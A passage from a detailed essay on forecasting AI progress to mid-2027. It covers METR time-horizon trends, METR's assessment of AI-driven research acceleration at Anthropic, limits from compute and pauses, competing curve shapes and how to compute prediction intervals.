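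Epoch AI's own table makes the date less clear. The best score among models without reasoning rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, then climbed to 137.6 by February 2025, a rate of about 11 points a year. These models may therefore also have begun to improve faster, several months before o1-mini. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been so far above the trend that the following year looks flat. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score, 120.8 to 130.1, is too wide to show which explanation is right.

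The usual explanation is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. In the 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on RL at Anthropic, told Patel that the biggest change of the past year was that "RL in language models has finally worked". He thought the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

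If RL caused the break, the faster slope may be temporary. If a company uses 1% of its training compute on RL and increases that amount thirtyfold each year while its total training compute grows fourfold, RL's share rises to 7.5% after one year and 56% after two. After that, RL compute can hardly grow faster than the total. *METR Time Horizons* bases its forecast of a slowdown on this argument. In an Alignment Forum comment, Matheus popst likewise suspects that the acceleration is temporary and comes from methods that started at very low baselines and are expensive to scale.

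By September 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index had shown no sign of this slowdown. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* does see one in the chart of 80% horizons. He thinks these horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies scaled RL, and returned to their earlier slope after o3.

Becker doubts that RL explains much of the break in METR's data. He suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train, since both need cheap automatic scoring. If so, the measured progress is real but covers an ever narrower part of the work people do. The harder tasks may also favor AI, for instance because a model can call the scoring function as often as it likes. About 20 effective data points may also be too few to tell a new slope from luck, although he adds that luck becomes less plausible as more points arrive. The resemblance to training tasks hardly matters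 for a forecast of METR's next measurements, because the steeper line is the right one to extend as long as companies train on similar tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI systems that help with AI research could steepen the slope again. In the formula above, a single doubling of training efficiency would raise the line by a fixed amount without changing its slope. Doubling the slope would require log10(E) to grow twice as fast. If raw compute accounts for half the progress and keeps growing as before, the other half would have to come three times as fast.

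METR therefore expected no dramatic acceleration when its staff went to Anthropic on 12 August 2026. They worked there until 29 October and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length on his blog, thezvi, they could see information that included unreleased models' scores, compute used for different kinds of training, records of efficiency gains, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

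METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Also weighing the other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate changes even more than the confidence interval suggests when METR varies its methods.

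The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier slope.

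Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough comparison between Anthropic and the whole field. The table shows the yearly rise in score from Claude 3 Opus, the best model of February 2024, to a model from late summer or autumn 2025, and then from that model to one from 2026.

| Models compared | Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers, to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 14.8 | 18.4 | 1.2 |
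| All developers, to GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, to Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, to Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 1.4 |

Each slope is calculated from two scores, and each score is uncertain by a few points, so the ratios are crude. Moving the break by two months is enough to erase the field's acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration is easier to see, but some of it is catching up. In September 2025 its best public model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. A company closing a gap must improve faster than the frontier for a time. METR also warns, as Infobae reports, that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, and the third column supports that.

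For this reason, a forecaster shouldn't simply multiply the public trend by 1.9. If the public frontier had followed METR's interval since Astra's release, the index would reach 184 to 199 by mid-2027, far above the 178.5 the ordinary slope gives.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, though Infobae stresses that METR considers this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's measured rate is 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

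Staff were far more enthusiastic. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they got about 12 times as much done as they would without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents increase a researcher's output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. He put this figure into several standard economic models and found in every one that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling assumptions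 and his conclusion.

More productive researchers still need chips to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but are limited by compute for experiments. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the program perhaps five times faster. That guess implies that speed grows roughly as the 0.7 power of compute. If labor's exponent is the remaining 0.3, researchers who get 12 times as much done make the company about 2.1 times as fast (12^0.3). The polls and METR's doubling could therefore both be right, though an offhand remark and a staff poll are a weak basis for the calculation.

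A competing explanation is that increased spending caused much of the progress. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and revenue pays for experiments, data, practice problems for RL and more staff as well as training runs. METR's finding about training compute rules out only part of this explanation. METR saw both the headcount and the compute figures, so it could weigh these inputs against the use of AI, but readers can't check how it did so. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because spending can keep the slope high only while it keeps multiplying, whereas research by AI could make the slope steeper with each new model.

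Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

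Anthropic's earlier statements had been more cautious in public than in private. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The slope of a company's internal progress can change months before outsiders learn of it. That matters more to a forecast than the dispute over the threshold, which has little bearing because 1.97 is so close to 2.

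### Slower growth of compute

If growing inputs keep the line straight, slower input growth should flatten it. Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin built a simple model in which all efficiency gains ultimately depend on compute, because researchers need compute to find them. When compute grows more slowly, so does efficiency, the other part of effective compute, and the model can produce long delays before AI reaches a given level.

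Suppose raw compute growth slows from 3.5-fold to twofold a year. Under Becker's assumption, a horizon that doubled every 131 days would then double every 237 days. If efficiency keeps improving at its old pace and accounts for half the progress, the doubling time would instead be 169 days.

Becker himself now thinks the delay may come too late to matter. Some efficiency gains don't need more compute, and AI labor could make up for slower growth in compute. He also writes that capabilities are improving so fast that models may pass remarkable milestones before compute growth slows.

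The limits people usually consider are money, chips and electricity. *METR Time Horizons* projects that companies could not continue the present expansion much past 2030, because it would cost trillions of dollars. A shortage of chips or electricity would also slow progress by reducing the growth of compute. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so companies should see a serious shortage coming. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in training compute, compute for experiments, data and algorithmic progress, and found no convincing evidence of one that would take effect within twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view changed several times as it received more information, and it examined only one company.

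Data could also run short if models can improve further only by running experiments in the physical world, and progress would then slow to the speed of those experiments. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares today's models to students who have learned mainly from textbooks, whereas scientists also have to make new observations. The post found no such slowdown in METR's data up to November 2025. METR's tasks are mostly software, where a model can test its work in seconds, so this problem should affect a forecast of METR's horizon less than a forecast about laboratory science.

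### Pauses and withheld models

Companies can also decide to go slower. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. METR's estimate for October was still about twice the old rate, but a month is too short to judge the call's effect because a model takes longer than that to develop.

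A pause in development shifts the line to the right. If all leading developers stopped for three months and then continued as before, the slope would be the same, but every later value would arrive three months late. If only one company pauses, its rivals may still set the next record on time, and the frontier hardly changes. A company that stops training but continues its research may later make up part of the delay.

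Withholding a finished model changes the public trend line even if research doesn't slow down. The three unreleased models in METR's assessment, for example, add no points to it. If a company withholds the model that would have set the next record on Epoch AI's index, the old record stands for about another 53 days, the usual gap between records, unless a competitor beats it first. A correct forecast for the best model in existence can therefore be wrong for the best public model.

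Trend lines don't account for decisions to pause or to shelve a release, and these decisions can only make a forecast too high.

### What could act before July 2027

The table shows how far each change would move the two measures by 30 June 2027 if it took full effect on 30 November 2026, 212 days earlier. On the reference lines, the index rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every 131 days. Over those 212 days, the index gains 8.1 points and the horizon grows 3.1-fold.

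| Change | Index, compared with the line | 50% horizon, compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Public frontier improves at 1.9 times the old rate | 7.3 points higher | 2.7 times as long |
| Public frontier improves at 1.3 times the old rate | 2.4 points higher | 1.4 times as long |
| Return to the older slopes (6 points a year, doubling in 212 days) | 4.6 points lower | 0.65 times as long |
| Compute growth falls from 3.5-fold to twofold a year, and all progress depends on compute | 3.6 points lower | 0.61 times as long |
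| All leading developers pause for three months | 3.5 points lower | 0.62 times as long |
| A company withholds one record model, and the old record stands 53 days longer | 2.0 points lower | 0.76 times as long |

Each of these changes moves the horizon by less than a factor of three. Uncertainty about the past slope matters about as much. Over the same 212 days, METR's doubling times of 89 and 196.5 days give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.5.

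A pause or a withheld model could take full effect at once, so even a decision in May 2027 could spoil a forecast for June. AI-assisted research is the most likely source of an upward surprise, because the acceleration has already happened at Anthropic. The models trained there between July and October, or their successors, could be public well before the target date. The public frontier would then show some of the acceleration METR measured, though probably less than the full 1.9, since part of that figure reflects Anthropic's slow start.

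If RL's early advantage has run out, the slope could also fall within seven months. The fall would probably be gradual, and two or three new models would not be enough to confirm it. A slowdown in compute is the least likely of these causes to make a large difference to a mid-2027 forecast. Companies will train most of the relevant models on chips they already have or will soon receive, and METR found no upcoming shortage at Anthropic.

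## Can the data tell a straight line from a curve?

Straight-line forecasts for mid-2027 can be wrong even if nothing about AI research changes before then. The points measured so far may lie on a curve that looks straight only because forecasters have seen part of it. The forecasts will be too high if that curve soon flattens and too low if it bends upward.

The answer depends on the measure. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the upward curve of time horizons show the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. Most of the dispute is about METR's time horizon.

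### Five shapes

In the formulas below, H is the horizon, H₀ its value at the start, t the time since then and D the first doubling time.

| Shape | Formula | Appearance on a logarithmic axis | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H = H₀ × 2^(t/D) | straight line | 2 |
| Sigmoid | H = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | straight at first, then flat at the ceiling L | 3 |
| Two segments | log2(H) = a + bt until time c, then a + bc + b′(t − c) | line with a kink | 4 |
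| Quadratic on a log scale | log2(H) = a + bt + ct² | steady bend | 3 |
| Superexponential | H = H₀ × (1 − αt/D)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α)) | ever steeper, infinite at t = D/α | 3 |

In the sigmoid, m is the date of the midpoint, also called the inflection, where H is half of L. The curve's relative growth rate is k(1 − H/L). When H is a tenth of the ceiling L, this rate is still 90% of its original value, and at the midpoint it is 50%. After the midpoint, H can double at most once more.

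In the superexponential formula, each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. If α is 10% and the first doubling takes 100 days, the next three take 90, 81 and 73 days. All the doublings together take a finite time, D/α, where D is the length of the first doubling. In this example, the curve would double infinitely many times within 1,000 days.

### A claim that the curve has already turned

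In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth. They say METR had found that sigmoid fits put the inflection far in the future. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models and got an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper in February 2026.

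Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. This large gap depends on measuring errors in raw minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, so a curve that puts it at 20 seconds, ten times too high, has a squared error of only 0.09. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by just 20% has a squared error of about 750.

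METR chose its line to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where a tenfold miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes and then compared both curves on that scale. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they evaluated all of them on the same data used for fitting.

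Later measurements provide a better test because the inflection date implies a ceiling. On METR's enlarged task suite, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 121 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5's was 214 minutes that August. A curve that follows these points passes through about 160 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so its ceiling is twice that, or about 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, more than twice the ceiling.

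The forecast is too low even after allowing for the change of task suite. On the original suite, where GPT-5 scored 137 minutes, the ceiling would be below 4.6 hours. Using GPT-5's higher score from the enlarged suite as the midpoint value gives a ceiling of 7.1 hours, well short of 12. Even that is generous, because GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint date. METR's March 2026 correction, which is already included in the 12-hour figure, would lower the ceiling further.

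METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so this measurement alone can't rule out a seven-hour ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on other tests, rose 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. At five points per doubling of the horizon, that is more than three doublings. If the trend were a sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025, the horizon would double less than once after GPT-5.

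### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for an AI model's base capabilities and one for its reasoning. The base sigmoid's inflection point is 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and the reasoning sigmoid's is 6 June 2026. If this model is right, reasoning drove most of the progress of the past two years, and progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

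According to a theorem, the product of several identical sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially until the last sigmoid reaches its midpoint. After that, it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. Growth that has looked exponential for years could therefore still stop soon.

The proof also shows that the product's growth slows in steps before it stops. Each sigmoid adds to the growth rate until it levels off, and then adds nothing. With four sigmoids, the growth rate falls from 4 units to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, so the curve steadily flattens on a logarithmic axis. METR's trend instead became steeper in 2024. To reproduce that, a stacked model needs a factor that stays flat for years and starts to rise when a new technology arrives. Nobody can infer from the earlier data when the next such factor will start to rise, and Ge and colleagues leave that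 question to experts on the technology.

Their second model, the stacked sigmoids, gives about the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would grow to about five hours by that date. The enlarged suite raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and a similar adjustment would raise five hours to almost eight. Opus 4.6 had already passed both figures in February. Both models were therefore too low before they began to differ, so this error is little help in deciding which shape is right.

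### Why early data can't show a ceiling

Data that rule out a ceiling of five or seven hours don't rule out one of 50 or 500. Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost identical to the exponential H = L × e^(k(t − m)), where L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint. Doubling L and moving m one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged. The early points therefore fit a low ceiling with an early midpoint about as well as a high ceiling with a later one.

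A sigmoid diverges slowly from an exponential with the same starting point. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the sigmoid is 10% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is lower by a factor of two. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so even a model at half the ceiling could easily appear to lie on the straight line. The newest points are the most useful for detecting a bend, but they are also the least reliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as the task suite saturates.

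Forecasters who expect fast progress run into the same problem. The timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027* includes a sigmoid for scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and predicted that models would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, in 2026. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal instead fitted the ceiling to the data and found that scores had almost reached it. Titotal points out that if the ceiling were 1.4, models would never reach 1.5. Forecasters have to assume a ceiling, and their results depend largely on which one they choose.

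Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids is technically true, since every process meets some physical or practical limit. But the slogan doesn't include a date for that limit, which a forecast for June 2027 needs.

Ge and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They say they aim to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. That narrower claim holds up, because the data alone can't rule out a plateau, although they now rule out the one that the first sigmoid predicted.

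### The upward bend in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply than its engineers. One of their two methods extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%.

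In the superexponential case, the forecasters set α at 10%. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the forecast reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, in December 2028, even before counting any speedup from AI doing AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. With α fixed at 10%, that range puts the date anywhere from April 2027 to September 2032.

titotal's central objection is that D/α doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. On this curve, those doublings would take 44 months, and all the remaining doublings up to infinity would take one more month. A Reddit user reran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still in mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

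To show how little the fit constrains the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. One was the superexponential with α at 8.4% and a first doubling time of 4.6 months. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also bends upward but never becomes infinite. They fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential gives an infinite horizon and quadexp gives a horizon of a few months. By ignoring some of the points, with plausible excuses, titotal drew six curves whose dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

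The forecasters' December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, agrees that people can draw many different lines through the data and that the recent speedup is weak evidence for superexponential growth. It rejects the nanosecond example, arguing that if growth is superexponential, a less capable model should also have a longer doubling time, so lowering the starting horizon requires shifting the whole curve to the right.

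That reply deals with the absurd case, but the date when the curve reaches infinity still depends on D and α, and the forecasters chose α largely by judgment. They started from 10%, then settled on a median of 8% for their next model after Lifland estimated from his own coding experience how hard successive doublings would be. At the same starting pace, this change delays that date by 11 months. The past data did rule out extreme values of α, since a curve with α at 30% fitted the data poorly.

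Errors in the model mattered even more. After titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted corrections and improvements, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug in how the model calculated research speedups accounted for nine months of the delay.

The case for an upward bend rests mainly on two conceptual arguments. The first is that METR measures task length in human time, so an AI that beats people on tasks of every length would, in principle, have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power, the curve must become vertical somewhere. The second is that a person who can plan, divide up work and correct mistakes can use these skills on a project of almost any length. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the step from one second to one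 day to require more new skills than the step from one year to a hundred thousand years.

titotal doubts that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and the world has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur could get through a week's job by following instructions, whereas a year's job calls for experience. The disagreement is about whether planning skills, once learned, transfer to much longer work. METR's enlarged suite has too few long tasks to settle it.

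Even if the conceptual arguments are right, they give little indication of when the bend begins. Lifland guesses that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 50% horizon reaches about one working month by mid-2027. His model uses the 80% horizon, which would be about one working week if the 50% horizon stays roughly four times as long. That would put mid-2027 near the start of the range in which he expects the bend.

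### Which shape fits best?

An informal analysis of METR's frontier models compared fitted curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for each parameter. The quadratic scored better than the straight line, and two straight segments scored better than both. The best break between the segments was in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons, some months before the first reasoning models.

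The penalty for extra parameters is mild: with 15 models, a 23% reduction in the sum of squared errors is enough to offset the segmented line's two extra parameters. The software also tries many break dates and keeps the best one, so it finds apparent breaks in noise more often than the penalty allows for. The comparison is also in-sample, so it can't show which shape would have predicted the later models.

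Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests prediction directly by fitting eight shapes to the early part of a series and measuring how far each one misses the later points. It then adds one more observation and repeats. Its main score covers the six months after each cutoff, nearly the same as the time from December 2026 to the target date.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models' line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. However, several curves that bend upward did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

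The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools. Companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the difference. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

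Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up. None of its eight formulas has a ceiling, and several can bend only upward. A good fit with two lines is therefore evidence against a constant slope since 2023, but not against a plateau.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It models the rise in ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The four shapes fit the data about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out observations differ by no more than about six points.

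| Growth of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

These are average dates, and "month" apparently means a calendar month of about 730 hours. With its doubling time of 4.3 months, the straight line would reach METR's working month of 167 hours about nine months earlier. The upward-bending curves reach the first threshold 8 to 10 months before the line does, and the second 25 to 31 months before.

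The post also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher objected in the comments that the analysis leaves out the oldest models. He expected a straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend to fit best over the whole period since GPT-2. When the author added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. But no single smooth curve handles the kink between the older and newer models well, and the author did not test a two-segment fit.

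### Mid-2027 and 2030

The effect of the choice of curve depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. The next table starts every curve from Opus 4.6's 12 hours on 5 February 2026. The exponential and the sigmoids start at a rate of one doubling per 131 days. The superexponential's first doubling also takes 131 days, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The quadratic starts with the same slope and curvature as the superexponential.

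| Shape | 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 40 hours | 38 hours | 40 hours |
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 167 hours | 98 hours | 167 hours |
| Exponential, or two segments with no new break | 180 hours | 59,000 hours (29 working years) |
| Quadratic on a log scale | 260 hours | 5.4 million hours (2,700 working years) |
| Superexponential, α = 10% | 310 hours | infinite since September 2029 |

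Leaving aside the 40-hour ceiling, the forecasts for mid-2027 differ by a factor of about three. Straight lines drawn from the same starting point with METR's published slopes give forecasts that differ by a factor of nine. A better estimate of the current slope would therefore improve a mid-2027 forecast more than settling whether the trend is curved.

Starting from a more recent date narrows the gap further. Over the 212 days from 30 November 2026 to the target date, the exponential grows 3.1-fold, the superexponential 3.2-fold, and a sigmoid that starts at a tenth of its ceiling 2.8-fold. Only a nearby ceiling makes much difference, since a sigmoid that starts at its midpoint grows 1.8-fold.

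In a forecast for 2030, the shape of the trend matters more than anything else in the calculation. Curves that today's data can't distinguish give horizons from one working week to infinity. Anyone who publishes a date for a 125-year horizon has chosen a shape, and has to defend that choice with an argument about how AI systems learn long tasks or what will limit them.

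## How wide should the range around a trend forecast be?

A forecast of 180 hours for mid-2027 is of little use without an estimate of how far off it may be. Forecasters usually express this as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 80%.

### Why a high R² says little

Charts of AI trends often come with an R², which measures how much of the variation in the data the line accounts for:

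R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A residual is the vertical distance between a point and the trend line. R² is one minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. If a trend spans many doublings, the second sum is large and R² is high almost automatically. Suppose models typically miss the line by 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. R² is about 0.94 if the models are spread evenly over ten doublings, but about 0.60 if they are spread over three, even though the typical miss is the same.

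*Think Fast* (2026) measures the time horizons of models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its trend line has an R² of 0.84 and a doubling time of 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days. Over 510 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of 8 at the shortest doubling time in that interval and by a factor of 1.7 at the longest.

R² can fall even when the measurements get better. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's logistic curve with one that assumes only that the success rate never rises with task length. The new curves predicted held-out results better, but the trend's R² fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days.

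### The formula

For a straight line fitted to n models, the prediction interval is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x−x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ−x̄)²)

Here ŷ is the line's value on the target date x. The residual spread s is the typical distance of a model from the line, √(sum of squared residuals/(n − 2)). The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For an 80% interval and about a dozen models, t is close to 1.37.

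The three terms under the root stand for different errors. The 1 is the future model's scatter around the line, which would remain even if the line were exactly right. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height, which shrinks as we add models. The last term is the uncertainty about the slope. It grows with the square of the distance between the target date and the average release date x̄, and it shrinks when the release dates xᵢ are spread over a longer period.

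Published ranges often leave out the scatter of individual models around the trend line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a line to METR's data and takes its range for the doubling time from the slope's confidence interval. The range in *The Customer Is the Builder* likewise covers only the spread of the fitted lines. Both ranges are correct for the trend but too narrow for forecasting a particular model's score.

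### A worked example with METR's frontier models

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's corrected horizons for 19 models. Thirteen of them had the longest horizon so far when they came out, counting GPT-4 as the first. The last column shows how far each of these thirteen lies above or below a least-squares line through them all.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | METR's 95% interval (minutes) | Distance from the line (doublings) |
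|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.0 | 2–8 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7.0 | 4–12 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 11.4 | 5–23 | −0.6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 20.3 | 12–33 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 20.5 | 10–40 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38.8 | 22–67 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60.4 | 33–107 | −0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 119.7 | 73–192 | +0.5 |
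| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 203.0 | 114–407 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 224.3 | 137–387 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293.0 | 161–639 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 352.2 | 191–862 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 718.8 | 319–3,950 | +0.8 |

With the horizon h in minutes, the line is

log2(h) = 0.59 + 2.79 × (years since 14 March 2023).

The fitted line has a doubling time of 131 days, an R² of 0.92 and a residual spread of 0.70 doublings. On 30 June 2027, 4.30 years after the start, it reaches 12.57 in log2 minutes, or 102 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6 with the same doubling time gives a much higher forecast of 180 hours, because Opus 4.6 lies 0.8 doublings above the line.

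The target date is 874 days after the average release date, so the three terms under the square root are 1, 0.08 and 0.71. They sum to 1.79, and the square root of that is 1.34. The 80% interval therefore extends 1.36 × 0.70 × 1.34, or 1.27 doublings, in each direction. This is a factor of 2.4, which gives a range of 42 to 245 hours.

### Another starting year

Starting the fit in 2024 drops only one model, GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that METR's horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, so the table also shows a fit that starts then.

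| Start of fit | Models | Doubling time | R² | Residual spread (doublings) | Forecast for 30 June 2027 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 131 days | 0.92 | 0.70 | 102 hours | 42–245 hours |
| 2024 | 12 | 105 days | 0.98 | 0.34 | 276 hours | 169–452 hours |
| October 2024 | 9 | 109 days | 0.95 | 0.39 | 236 hours | 119–468 hours |

Dropping GPT-4 multiplies the forecast by 2.7. The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 each lie outside the other's 80% interval, so at least one of these intervals is misleading. The formula gives no indication of this, because it is based on the assumption that the chosen models all follow one straight line.

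The residuals suggest that the models don't follow a single log-linear trend. Six models in a row lie below the line from 2023, and five of the next six lie above it. That pattern favors the steeper line for a short forecast, but the faster pace may prove temporary, which is a reason to keep the slower line.

### Errors in single horizons

METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is more than twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as its interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55 hours.

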